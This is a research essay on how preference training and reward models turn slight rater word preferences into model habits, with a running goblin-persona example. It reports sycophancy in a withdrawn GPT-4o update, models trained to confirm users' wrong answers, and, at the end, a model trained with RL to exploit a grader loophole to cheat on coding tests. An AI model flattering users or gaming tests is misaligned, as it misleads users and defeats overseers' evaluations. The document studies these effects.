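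The exclusions also affect the result, though it isn't clear in which direction. Removing people who click at random should make any real preference easier to see. But Juzek and Ward suggest, as one explanation, that hurried raters skim unfamiliar text and take certain words as a sign of quality. If so, the people they removed for speed or inattention may resemble the raters most responsible for the preference. The recruits also earned an average of $15 an hour, much more than many commercial raters get.

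### Is it the words, and is it the preference training?

Even if raters clearly preferred the abstracts with more of the favoured words, the words might not be the reason. Llama wrote each version from scratch, so two versions of the same abstract can also differ in sentence structure, emphasis and coherence. Juzek and Ward looked for such differences between the pairs and saw no clear pattern, but they acknowledge that they can't exclude one. A cleaner test would replace only a single favoured word with a plain synonym. It would need many more ratings because the two texts would differ so little, and Juzek and Ward chose texts that differed widely to avoid needing so many.

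The comparison of Base with Instruct has a similar weakness, because Instruct has been through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, safety training and training in tool use, as well as DPO. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these other stages is known to cause overuse of words. But fine-tuning on example answers that often use "nuanced" could also teach a model to overuse the word.

The developers of OLMo-2, an open family of models, publish a version from after each training stage, so the effects of SFT and DPO can be measured separately. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how much each stage narrowed the range of text in the models' stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced the range by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. Range is not the same as word choice, but since SFT also narrowed the range,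 it is unsafe to attribute every change between Base and Instruct to preference training.

Testing more models doesn't solve this problem by itself. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, extended the comparison to six model families and 42,000 abstracts, and again found overused words, among them "additionally" and "strategy". They present one of their measures as isolating the effect of preference learning, but it compares Base with Instruct models. The Instruct models have had both instruction tuning and preference training, so the measure can't separate the effects of the two. A companion paper, *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias* (Ming, Hernandez and Juzek, 2026), uses more cautious wording in its opening, where it describes the overuse as "thought to partly originate" in the preference stage.

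There is also some evidence that preference training does not always produce a verbal tic. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a stock construction in Mandarin answers from 12 versions of five open model families, including Tülu and OLMo versions that had been through DPO. Ten of the 12 used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 in human writing and 2.38 to 8.68 in models the researchers accessed through online services. If the online models' heavy use comes from training, it must depend on what their developers trained on or rewarded, and not simply on the use of SFT or DPO.

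### Did "delve" come from Nigerian raters?

In April 2024, Alex Hern offered an explanation in the Guardian for ChatGPT's use of "delve" that many people have since repeated. In the passage that Ugwuanyi quotes, Hern says the word is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English, and that Nigerian workers who trained ChatGPT passed it on. He says the workers supplied "examples of input and output", which would pass the word on through SFT. Juzek and Ward's rating experiments test a different route, in which raters prefer answers that contain the word.

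The evidence on usage is mixed. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found "delve" about four times as often in a sample of Nigerian English as in a sample of American English. But Chooi counted bigrams (pairs of neighbouring words), and only five in the Nigerian sample contained "delve". A word in the middle of a sentence belongs to two bigrams, so this is perhaps three uses of the word.

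Juzek and Ward searched a collection of national varieties of English, most with about a million words each, and found none in which the 21 words were especially common. Ugwuanyi checked "delve into" in a much larger collection of online news. The highest rates were in Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, among others, while Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. This evidence counts against Hern's claim but doesn't settle it, because Ugwuanyi doesn't give the national rates or separate the years before ChatGPT from those after, and the collection contains news rather than business correspondence. It is also odd that the Indian recruits of 2024 marked "delve" down if Indian English favours it.

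In the main experiment, Chooi tested whether Nigerian workers had influenced the language of Meta's models more broadly. Scale AI, which supplies human labelling to AI developers, closed its platform in Nigeria between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Chooi compared the bigrams in each model's answers, before and after post-training, with those in the Nigerian and American samples. Post-training moved Llama 2 towards the Nigerian sample and Llama 3.1 slightly away from it. Llama 2 also avoided contractions, writing "it is" where Llama 3.1 would write "it's", and Chooi links this to the formality of Nigerian English.

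This is the best evidence that raters' dialect has any influence, but it has large gaps. Chooi only infers that Meta used Scale AI's Nigerian workers, and Meta may have changed much else between the two models. The samples may also differ in subject and genre. The phrases that marked the American sample include "do you", "i was" and "and then", which could reflect more conversation or storytelling in that sample rather than nationality.

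The experiment doesn't help explain "delve" itself. Post-training raised the count from one bigram to seven in Llama 2 and from two to 12 in Llama 3.1, out of roughly a quarter of a million each time. Llama 3.1, which supposedly had no Nigerian raters, ended up using the word more. Chooi notes that the increase was proportionally larger in Llama 2, as Hern's claim would predict, but rightly draws no conclusion from such small numbers.

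The evidence for Kenyan raters is even weaker. Juzek and Ward cite reports on where companies hire, including one by Time on Kenyan workers whom OpenAI used to make ChatGPT less toxic. That work is different from choosing the better-written of two answers.

The overuse extends well beyond English. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had GPT-4.1-mini complete news sentences in 34 languages and compared the results with the original endings. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the most overused words in 24 of the languages, and nouns meaning "importance" in 20. One national variety of English is not an obvious cause of this pattern, but it is a possible one because, as Juzek suggests, a preference learned from English feedback could carry over to words of similar meaning in other languages.

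The dialect claim is therefore still a hypothesis, with a little evidence for its general form and almost none for "delve". The raters' youth or working conditions could instead explain their word preferences, and neither of Juzek and Ward's experiments separates these effects from that of dialect.

### Asking which answer is nerdier

Juzek and Ward (2025) asked all their participants which alternative they "overall prefer". A developer who wants to train a persona has reason to ask a narrower question, such as which answer is more playful, and raters would then judge by different cues.

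A rater comparing two correct and equally clear explanations of a memory leak, one of which calls the leak a gremlin, might pick either as the better explanation. If asked for the more playful one, the same rater will pick the one with the gremlin. A request for style may therefore tie the choice to individual words more tightly than a request for quality does, because style depends largely on words. It need not favour any one word, however. Playfulness can also come from a pun or an absurd comparison, and if the answers vary enough, the raters' choices will be spread over all of these.

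Style instructions may affect raters' vocabulary. Ugwuanyi cites a 2022 study of data annotators from six countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria, who felt constrained by strict quality-control instructions that were based on Western norms and tended to remove the annotators' own English. If instructions can suppress raters' usual words, they could presumably also encourage new ones. The reactions to "delve" also suggest that raters' liking for a word can change with what they have heard about it.

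A style instruction could plausibly change which words raters favour, but Juzek and Ward did not test this because they kept the question fixed in their experiments.

Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could write pairs of answers that are identical except for one image, a goblin in one and an equally playful overstuffed cupboard in the other, and randomly assign raters to choose either the better answer or the nerdier one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between the two groups, they would need about 1,600 usable ratings for each question, roughly the size of the 2025 experiment, and somewhat more to allow for people who rate many pairs. OpenAI has not disclosed whether people or a model scored its Nerdy answers, but the same pairs would work with a judging model if it were given the written criteria instead of the question.

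If mentioning a goblin helped a response only when raters were looking for nerdiness, the instruction would have created the preference, and a developer could look for the fault in its wording. If it helped equally under both questions, the raters just like goblins, as Amanda Askell hoped.

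## How does a reward model turn a slight preference into a strong one?

Juzek and Ward's raters chose the word-rich abstract 52.4% of the time. A preference this slight can grow in two steps into a habit that users complain about. First, the reward model can rely on a feature more heavily than the raters did. Then the training that follows can push the policy far beyond what the reward model learned. The second step can happen even if the reward model records the 52.4% preference perfectly, because the usual training objective can produce a policy that chooses the favoured version nearly every time.

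### Changing one feature at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of answers that were nearly the same except for one feature. They did this for five features common in chatbot prose: length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

GPT-4o answered a question, then rewrote the answer to add a feature such as jargon. It then rewrote the jargon version to take the jargon out. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original answer, because a rewrite changes other things too. This gave 100 pairs for each feature. They scored the pairs with four open reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data, and had three people judge each pair. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, because the questions required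 knowledge of language research.

They also checked how often annotators in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs chose the answer with a given feature when the other answer lacked it. The table combines these results where the paper gives them.

| Feature | Chosen in the training data | Scored higher by the reward models in the test pairs | Chosen by the human majority in the test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
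| Structure | 65.5% | 89.5% | about as often as by the models |
| Length | not given | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 47.5% | 20.9% |

The models' 89.5% preference for structure was close to that of the human judges. The models and the human majority disagreed on only about 15% of these pairs, the lowest figure for any feature. Length and jargon are clearer problems, because the models chose the altered version about 26 percentage points more often than people did. The models also chose the vague answer about 61% of the time, and they disagreed with the human judges on more than half of the vagueness pairs.

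(The paper's appendix gives the instruction for removing flattery where the instruction for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying slip. If GPT-4o really received that instruction, the structure pairs may differ less in structure than intended.)

Over all five features, the models' choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Random choices would conflict in 50%, so the agreement is poor, partly because the human verdicts were unreliable. The paper measures agreement among the three judges by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three people voting at random would average 75%, or slightly less if they sometimes voted for a tie. The judges averaged 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy, so on those features the majority for any single pair was close to noise, and no reward model could have predicted it well. People's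 overall preferences across many pairs are more reliable. They chose the longer answer in only a third of about 90 pairs, which is unlikely to be chance.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in a feature between two answers with which answer won. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 when a reward model picked the winner and −0.12 when people did. The researchers describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices, but that compares only the sizes of the correlations. The opposite signs show that the models favored features these people slightly disliked, so the models departed from the people's taste rather than exaggerating it.

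### A slight lean becomes a firm verdict

It is harder to tell whether the reward models exaggerated the preferences of the annotators who produced their training data. In the table, the preference for structure rises from 65.5% in the data to 89.5% in the models' choices, while the preference for jargon falls from 54.4% to 47.5%. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because an answer with jargon in the training data also differed in many other ways from the answer it was compared with.

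Even the rise for structure doesn't prove that a reward model overvalued it. Suppose people choose a list 65.5% of the time over an otherwise identical answer in prose. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this is a score gap of log(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64. A reward model that has learned exactly this gap will score the list higher in 100% of such pairs, because its scores don't vary the way raters' choices do. Counting wins therefore shows how reliably a feature raises the score, but little about how much. This consistency also explains some of the difference in size between +0.36 and −0.12, but not the difference in sign.

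Models judge more consistently than people do, so replacing human preference data with a model's choices can widen the reward gap. If a judging model picks the list in 89.5% of pairs, a new reward model trained on these picks will learn a gap of log(0.895 / 0.105) ≈ 2.1 points, more than three times the gap implied by the human choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three judging models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people and somewhat less than that for the four reward models.

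None of the five features is a single word. The closest thing to a measurement for particular words comes from *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which tested five reward models, including the one that led a standard leaderboard. The researchers put the phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before correct answers to factual and mathematical questions. The share of questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer above an incorrect one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Hedging may make a correct answer slightly worse, but it shouldn't make it worse than a wrong one. So a stock phrase can strongly affect a reward model's scores, though the experiment didn't compare the models with human raters.

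### Scores that depend on whose style it is

A reward model can also respond to an overall writing style. Fein and colleagues asked whether the same five reward models favour text that resembles a particular language model's output. They took 4,800 answers that 24 models had written to real users' prompts, and computed how probable each answer was under ten open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. To measure how typical an answer is of Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, they took its probability per byte under Qwen2.5-7B and subtracted the median under the other nine. They subtracted the median because some text is predictable for every model.

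They then correlated typicality with the reward, using ranks instead of raw values. For each reward model, the average size of the correlation across the ten language models was between 0.08 and 0.12. Every reward model also had single cases between 0.2 and 0.4 in size, some positive and some negative. Squaring these correlations suggests that roughly 1% of the variation in ranking is associated with style on average, and 4% to 16% in the single cases. The effect was as strong in the newest reward models as in an older and much weaker one.

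Fein and colleagues find that reward scores are associated with model-specific styles, and they describe the rewards as contaminated. The association could also arise because answers typical of a good model are good answers. The analysis doesn't hold quality constant and includes no human ratings of the same texts. Even so, the association is enough to make the choice of reward model matter. If a developer trains a policy on a reward that favours the policy's own style, the policy gains points for writing more like itself. Some of a reward model's preference for a style may come from the language model it was built from, rather than from the preference data.

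### Why the policy goes further than the score

Even if the reward model had none of these faults and its scores matched the raters' average preference exactly, the policy could still exaggerate that preference. A short derivation shows why.

The starting point is the usual RL objective, written out for a single prompt:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

The sums run over all possible answers y. Since r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

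J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ].

The expression under the fraction line is not a probability distribution, because it need not add up to one. Call its total Z, and divide by Z to get a distribution that does:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting this into J gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best possible policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) credits this result to earlier work. It also holds for a policy trained by DPO.

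Dividing π*(A) by π*(B) removes Z and leaves the odds of one answer against another:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

If raters choose A over B with probability p, the Bradley–Terry formula makes the score gap r(A) − r(B) equal to log(p / (1 − p)). The odds of A against B therefore grow by a factor of

(p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

Training raises the raters' odds of choosing A over B to the power 1/β. When β is 1, a policy that started out writing A and B equally often ends up writing A as often as raters chose it. A β of 0.1 raises the raters' odds to the tenth power, and a β of 0.02 raises them to the fiftieth.

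### What becomes of 52.4%

For p = 0.524, the odds are 1.10 and the score gap is 0.096. The table shows the result for policies that initially wrote the favoured version in 50% and 1% of answers.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share, starting from 50% | Share, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52.4% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 72% | 2.6% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 87% | 6.5% |
| 0.02 | about 120 | 99% | 55% |

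A weak KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because a habit adds little KL divergence. If a policy goes from using the favoured version in 1% of its answers to using it in all of them, and changes nothing else, the KL divergence rises by log 100, or about 4.6. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.46 points, far more than the 0.096 points to be gained, so the habit stays rare. With β at 0.02, the penalty is 0.092 points, slightly less than the gain.

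In this way, raters with only a slight preference can produce a policy with a strong one. However, the calculation is idealised, and each of its assumptions needs some care.

In practice, a reward model may not learn the average preference exactly, and the gaps between its scores can be much too wide. Most preference pairs have only one verdict, and a network large enough to tell the pairs apart can keep lowering its training loss by moving the two scores further apart. Fein and colleagues report that the average gap between better and worse answers on a standard test was 2.8 points for a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI and 20.2 for one from Skywork. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 20.2 points means odds of about 600 million to one, and no group of raters is that certain. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the scores. A value that restrains a policy trained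 on the first model's scores would restrain one trained on the second's far less, unless the developer rescaled the scores beforehand.

The calculation also assumes that training reaches the optimum. Real training stops earlier, and it can't adjust the probability of each answer separately because all answers come from the same weights. Training depends on which answers the policy writes. If a policy mentions goblins in 1% of its answers and writes eight answers to each task, then on 92% of tasks none of the answers will mention goblins, and training will have no mention to reinforce. A rare habit therefore grows slowly at first and can grow faster as the word becomes common.

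The gap of 0.096 applies to a whole abstract, not to a single word. If ten favoured words shared it equally, each would be worth about 0.0096 points, and its odds would grow by a factor of only 1.1 at β = 0.1 and 1.6 at β = 0.02. But a reward model that adds points for every occurrence would reward the policy for repeating the word, even though the raters never had the chance to endorse repetition.

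The size of the raters' preference is uncertain. Juzek and Ward's mixed-effects model implies a standard error of 0.016, which gives a 95% interval from about 49.3% to 55.5%. At β = 0.1, the multiplier could therefore be anywhere from about 0.7, which would make the favoured version rarer, to about 9. Training amplifies sampling error in the preference data just as it amplifies real preferences, so a model can pick up a habit because of which raters happened to take part.

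### When the average points the wrong way

So far the calculation has used a single score gap, but some answers with goblins will be better than others. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out what happens when scores vary in this way. They study answers that agree with a user's false belief, but the mathematics holds for any feature that an answer either has or lacks.

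Let q be the share of the original policy's answers that contain a goblin. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over these answers, and m₀ the same average over the rest. The optimal policy's share of goblin answers then changes by

q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

(Shapira and colleagues' β is the inverse of the β used here.) The factor q(1 − q) is close to zero when the feature is very rare or nearly universal, so training has little effect unless the feature varies enough between answers. The sign of the change depends on whether m₁ exceeds m₀. When β is large, that depends on which group has the higher average score. When β is small, the exponential gives the highest-scoring answers in each group so much weight that a few of them can outweigh all the others.

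In an example with invented numbers, every answer without a goblin scores 0. Of the answers with one, 95% score −0.2 because the joke falls flat, and 5% score +1 because it works. Answers with a goblin average −0.14, which is worse than answers without one. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of a goblin by 0.91, but at β = 0.2 it multiplies them by 7.8. Nearly all of that growth comes from answers in which the joke works, so an ideal policy would learn to make goblin jokes that work. A real policy can't always predict which jokes will work, so it may just learn to mention goblins more often. An audit that compares average scores would not explain the increase.

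Overall percentages can also mislead in the preference data. If a Bradley–Terry reward model fits the raters perfectly, its average gap equals the average of the log-odds in the individual pairs, which is not the same as the log-odds of the overall percentage. Suppose raters choose the goblin version 56% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 5% of the time in the tenth, where the question is about a child's medicine. Overall they choose it 50.9% of the time, but the average gap is −0.08, because the strong preference against it in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preferences for it in the other nine. Juzek and Ward's 52.4% is an overall percentage, so converting it into a single gap of 0.096 assumes that preferences did not vary widely from pair to pair.

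Shapira and colleagues tested part of their theory experimentally. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored the responses with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. They then had a language model write N answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. As N grew, agreement with the mistake rose on the prompts where agreeing responses had the higher average score and fell on the others.

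The result confirms the direction of the effect. This was expected, since selecting by score should favour whatever scores well, though less certain because the average gap was measured on responses from a different model. The experiment doesn't test whether the size of the gap predicts the size of the change, which the table for 52.4% assumes.

How much a preference is amplified also depends on the method. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores. Suppose a policy mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, and those answers score slightly higher. If the scores differ for no other reason, choosing the best of 64 answers raises the share to 47%, however small the advantage. But if the scores also vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of one point, an advantage of 0.096 raises the share only to about 1.25%. A small bonus therefore decides the outcome mainly when the candidates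 are otherwise equal. That may be more common under a persona reward, where eight answers can all be correct and differ only in their jokes.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

OpenAI included user ratings in the reward when it trained an update to GPT-4o that it later withdrew. The company finished releasing the update in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt in response on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

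In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, gives more detail and is more cautious about the cause. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

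A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose agreeing with the user loses 0.2 points under the primary signal and gains 0.2 under the thumbs signal. If the primary signal has all the weight, agreeing lowers the reward by 0.2, and at β = 0.1 training multiplies the odds of agreement by 0.14. If the developer gives the primary signal 40% of the weight and the thumbs signal 60%, agreeing raises the reward by 0.04, and training multiplies the odds by 1.5. The odds of agreement are then about eleven times what they would be under the primary signal alone, even though neither signal has changed. A slight preference can therefore stay hidden as long as another signal opposes it.

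Users also judge the answers to their own prompts, which hired raters usually don't. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes a reward more sycophantic, because people who hold a mistaken belief will mark down an answer that corrects it. They don't test the conjecture, and OpenAI says only that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable responses.

The case resembles a lexical tic. A single warm sentence is harmless, as is a single mention of a goblin, but many of them become a problem. As with a tic, the usual checks missed the problem. OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model, but the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward used, so it was poorly suited to revealing a fault in that reward. Some expert testers said the model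 felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

The case also differs from word habits in ways that limit how much it can prove about them. Whether an answer is sycophantic depends on what the user has said, so counting words would not detect it. The correlation was also not spurious, as one with an irrelevant date would be, because users who pressed thumbs-up presumably did enjoy the answer. OpenAI later decided that it did not want to satisfy that preference. It has not published score gaps, weights or results from retraining without the thumbs signal, so its explanation rests on its own early judgment that several changes acted together.

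One remedy OpenAI announced was to let users choose from multiple default personalities, and Nerdy was later one of them. The two cases differ most in where the reward applied. OpenAI describes the thumbs signal as coming from across ChatGPT, with no persona attached, so it could affect ordinary users without first spreading from a persona. The Nerdy reward applied under only one system prompt. In the derivation above, each prompt has its own optimal policy, and a reward that is absent under a prompt leaves the answers to that prompt unchanged. An ideally trained model would therefore have confined the goblin habit to the Nerdy persona.

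## Why does a habit rewarded under one persona appear without it?

A real policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so it can't optimize its answer to each one separately. An update that makes mentions of goblins more likely under the Nerdy persona will usually change how likely they are without it. The habit would stay confined to the persona only if something made it less likely in ordinary answers, and almost nothing does.

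The Nerdy reward doesn't apply to ordinary answers, so it can't penalise goblins there. A general reward might give a lower score to an answer about paracetamol that mentions a goblin, but only if the policy writes such an answer. If 0.03% of ordinary answers mention a goblin and the policy writes eight answers per task, a goblin appears in only about one ordinary task in 400. The KL penalty does little to discourage goblins either. If the rate quadruples to 0.12%, the KL divergence rises by about 0.0008, which at β = 0.1 lowers the reward by less than a ten-thousandth of a point.

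### Equal growth from a shared change

OpenAI found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt during training. A change shared by all contexts would produce this pattern. Before choosing each token, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities:

p(w | c) = exp(z_w(c)) / Σ_v exp(z_v(c)).

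Here c is the text so far and z_w(c) is the logit of the word w. (Real models may split "goblin" into several tokens, which doesn't affect the argument.) Suppose training adds the same amount δ to the logit of "goblin" in every context and changes nothing else. The new probability is

p′ = p · e^δ / (1 + p(e^δ − 1)).

When p is small, the denominator is close to 1, so the probability grows by a factor of about e^δ whatever the context. A δ of 1.01 gives a factor of 2.75, the overall rise in "goblin" after GPT-5.1. A probability of one in a million becomes 2.75 in a million, and one in a thousand becomes 2.745 in a thousand. A persona that used the word 78 times as often as the others would therefore still use it about 78 times as often. The factor is smaller for common words, so a probability of 50% rises only to 73%.

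The final layer of the network suggests why training might add a similar amount everywhere. There the logit is u_w · h(c), where h(c) is the hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the context, and u_w is a list of weights belonging to the word. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. When a rewarded answer in a Nerdy context c_N contains "goblin", training changes the word's weights by

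a(1 − p) · h(c_N),

where a depends on the size of the reward and the learning rate. In any other context c, the logit therefore changes by a(1 − p) times h(c_N) · h(c). If the two hidden states are alike, the logit changes by about the same amount in both. A model that is about to call a bug a "classic little" something is probably in a similar state whether or not the persona is on. Training changes the deeper layers too, so this is only a sketch.

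A single word may also spread more easily than a skill. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) measured how coherent rewarded answers are across prompts in RL. Correct answers scored only +0.03, presumably because each problem needs its own answer, while an exploit string that worked on every prompt was coherent. "Goblin" resembles the exploit string because the same word can appear in an answer to almost any question.

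OpenAI has not tested the interpretation that the personas share a change, and the finished models don't fit a perfectly uniform change. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions of goblins grew 39.8-fold under Nerdy and 1.6-fold under Default. On a logarithmic scale, which is the right one for comparing changes in logits, the increase under Default was 13% of the increase under Nerdy. The figure was 35% for Friendly, 46% for Cynical and 58% for Quirky, while mentions fell slightly under Efficient and Professional. This order is roughly what we would expect if the habit spread most to the personas most like Nerdy. However, OpenAI may have trained each of those personas with its own reward, which could also have favoured goblins.

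### Training goblins into small models

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested whether resemblance between personas determines how far a habit spreads. They start from the idea that a chat model's default persona, the helpful assistant that answers when no system prompt asks for anything else, influences all its other personas. If so, a habit trained under a persona close to the default should spread, because the training alters the part of the model that the personas share, while a habit trained under a more distant persona should stay confined to that persona.

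The study covered four habits: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, confirming a user's wrong answer, and cheating on coding tests. For the goblin data, Qwen3-4B answered 10,000 user prompts under the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, plus an instruction to always include a goblin. Only the answers that followed this instruction were kept. One of them, a reply to a user asking for the time in Perth, mentions "the ancient wisdom of the goblins".

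They then fine-tuned two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on each of the four sets of examples under 15 system prompts, making 120 fine-tuned models. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", a merchant, an angel and an amnesiac. The goblin examples were the same each time, so only the prompt in front of them varied. The training was SFT on finished answers, with no reward.

For each model, Zhao and colleagues measured narrowness:

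narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts.

A model that mentions goblins in 60% of answers under its training prompt and 10% elsewhere has a narrowness of 50 percentage points, the difference between the two rates. This measure excludes prompts that explicitly ask for the habit.

They also measured how far each persona was from the default before any fine-tuning. They ran 10,000 web texts through the model under each prompt and averaged its hidden states at the last input token to get one vector per prompt. The distance between two personas is one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, averaged over a band of middle layers.

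Habits tended to be narrower when the training prompt was further from the default. The average correlation across the four habits was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. The abstract mistakenly says that narrowness rises with similarity to the default. Squaring the correlations suggests that distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in narrowness in Qwen and a third in Llama. Rank correlations, which are less sensitive to extreme cases, were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47. Zhao and colleagues warn that the relationship is stronger for some habits than others and that distance can't predict how far a particular habit will spread.

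The habit clearly carried over to other prompts when models were trained to mention goblins under the blandest prompt, "You are a helpful assistant". After this training, Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. Llama's rates were 60.1% and 50.5%. The other prompts included noir detective and Python programmer personas, and a ban on goblins similar to the one OpenAI put in Codex.

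Zhao and colleagues used activation patching to find where the habit was located. This method replaces some of a model's internal values with those from another model and checks whether the behaviour changes. They put the original model's values back into the fine-tuned one, a layer at a time, at either the system prompt or the assistant header, a short marker that comes before every answer and is identical under every persona.

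When a goblin habit was narrow, restoring the values at the system prompt removed much of it, and restoring those at the header did little. For the model trained as a helpful assistant, the reverse was true. In a model trained to cheat on coding tests under the same bland prompt, restoring the header at a single layer cut cheating from 72% to 46%. These results are some physical evidence for a shared change, because every chat contains the header, so a habit triggered by it can appear under any persona.

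### When the goblins stayed put

These results only partly fit OpenAI's case. OpenAI reported that its goblin habit spread, but when Zhao and colleagues trained the habit under the playful-mentor prompt alone, it barely spread, with a narrowness of 61.9 points.

The models' training history may explain the difference. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues first trained a habit with no system prompt, then trained it again under a persona prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed the habit, averaged over three personas. The number before the slash is for the persona prompt, and the number after it is for other prompts.

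| Habit | Trained without a system prompt | Trained under a persona | Trained both ways, in that order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | 40.2 / 46.4 | 63.8 / 0.4 | 72.8 / 68.0 |
| Confirming wrong answers | 60.5 / 52.3 | 67.1 / 46.1 | 77.5 / 70.8 |
| Cheating on tests | 74.2 / 64.5 | 78.0 / 27.0 | 76.8 / 71.0 |

After training only under a persona, the model mentioned goblins in 0.4% of its answers under other prompts, compared with 68.0% if it had first learned the habit without a system prompt. That first stage alone produced 46.4%, so the persona training added 21.6 points through transfer to prompts it never used.

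ChatGPT had some history of using such words. A language blogger's ChatGPT chats contain "gremlin" from November 2024, and OpenAI measured a rise in such words across ChatGPT in November 2025. If the default persona already used them, the Nerdy reward may have strengthened a habit that the personas shared. But ChatGPT's early rate was surely far below 46%, so the comparison is only rough.

Part of the conflict comes from the units. Narrowness is measured in percentage points, while OpenAI compared proportions. In the models trained only under a persona, goblins were about 160 times as common under the training prompt as elsewhere (63.8% / 0.4%). In ChatGPT, they were about 78 times as common under Nerdy. The two habits were similarly concentrated by ratio, and both would look narrow in percentage points. But a rate of 0.4% is one answer in 250, which plenty of ChatGPT users would notice.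 If the untrained model mentioned goblins in one answer out of 10,000, that rate would be a 40-fold increase.

When transfer is measured in percentage points, it is easier to see in a model that already has the habit. After the first stage, training under a persona multiplied the odds of a goblin appearing outside that persona by about 2.5. The same multiplier would raise odds of one in 10,000 to one in 4,000, which the table would round to zero. The two-stage experiment therefore shows that earlier training affects how visible the spread is, but it doesn't cleanly show how much earlier training affects the underlying change.

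In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues moved the playful-mentor persona closer to the default without mentioning goblins. They trained a model under the mentor prompt to give the answers it would have given without a system prompt, using 8,000 web texts as inputs. This cut the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. They then trained the habits under the mentor prompt as before. Narrowness fell from 18.5 points to −0.1 for cheating and from 26.0 to 5.6 for confirming wrong answers, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins.

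Even with that smaller drop, goblins elsewhere must have gone from almost none to about one answer in ten, if the rate under the mentor prompt held steady. Resemblance to the default therefore seems to be one cause of the spread, but not the only one, because the distances don't match the order of the goblin results. When the researchers trained the mentor to answer like other personas, the habit spread more when it imitated the competitor (distance 0.0137, narrowness 55.0) than when it imitated the amnesiac (0.0100 and 58.9), despite the greater distance.

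### Does it happen in reinforcement learning?

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have trained a goblin habit with RL, but Zhao and colleagues used RL to train a habit of cheating. Qwen3-4B solved programming problems under a system prompt that described it as an expert Python programmer. A loophole in the grader let the model define its own test function and receive full marks for a wrong solution. Before training, the model never used this loophole.

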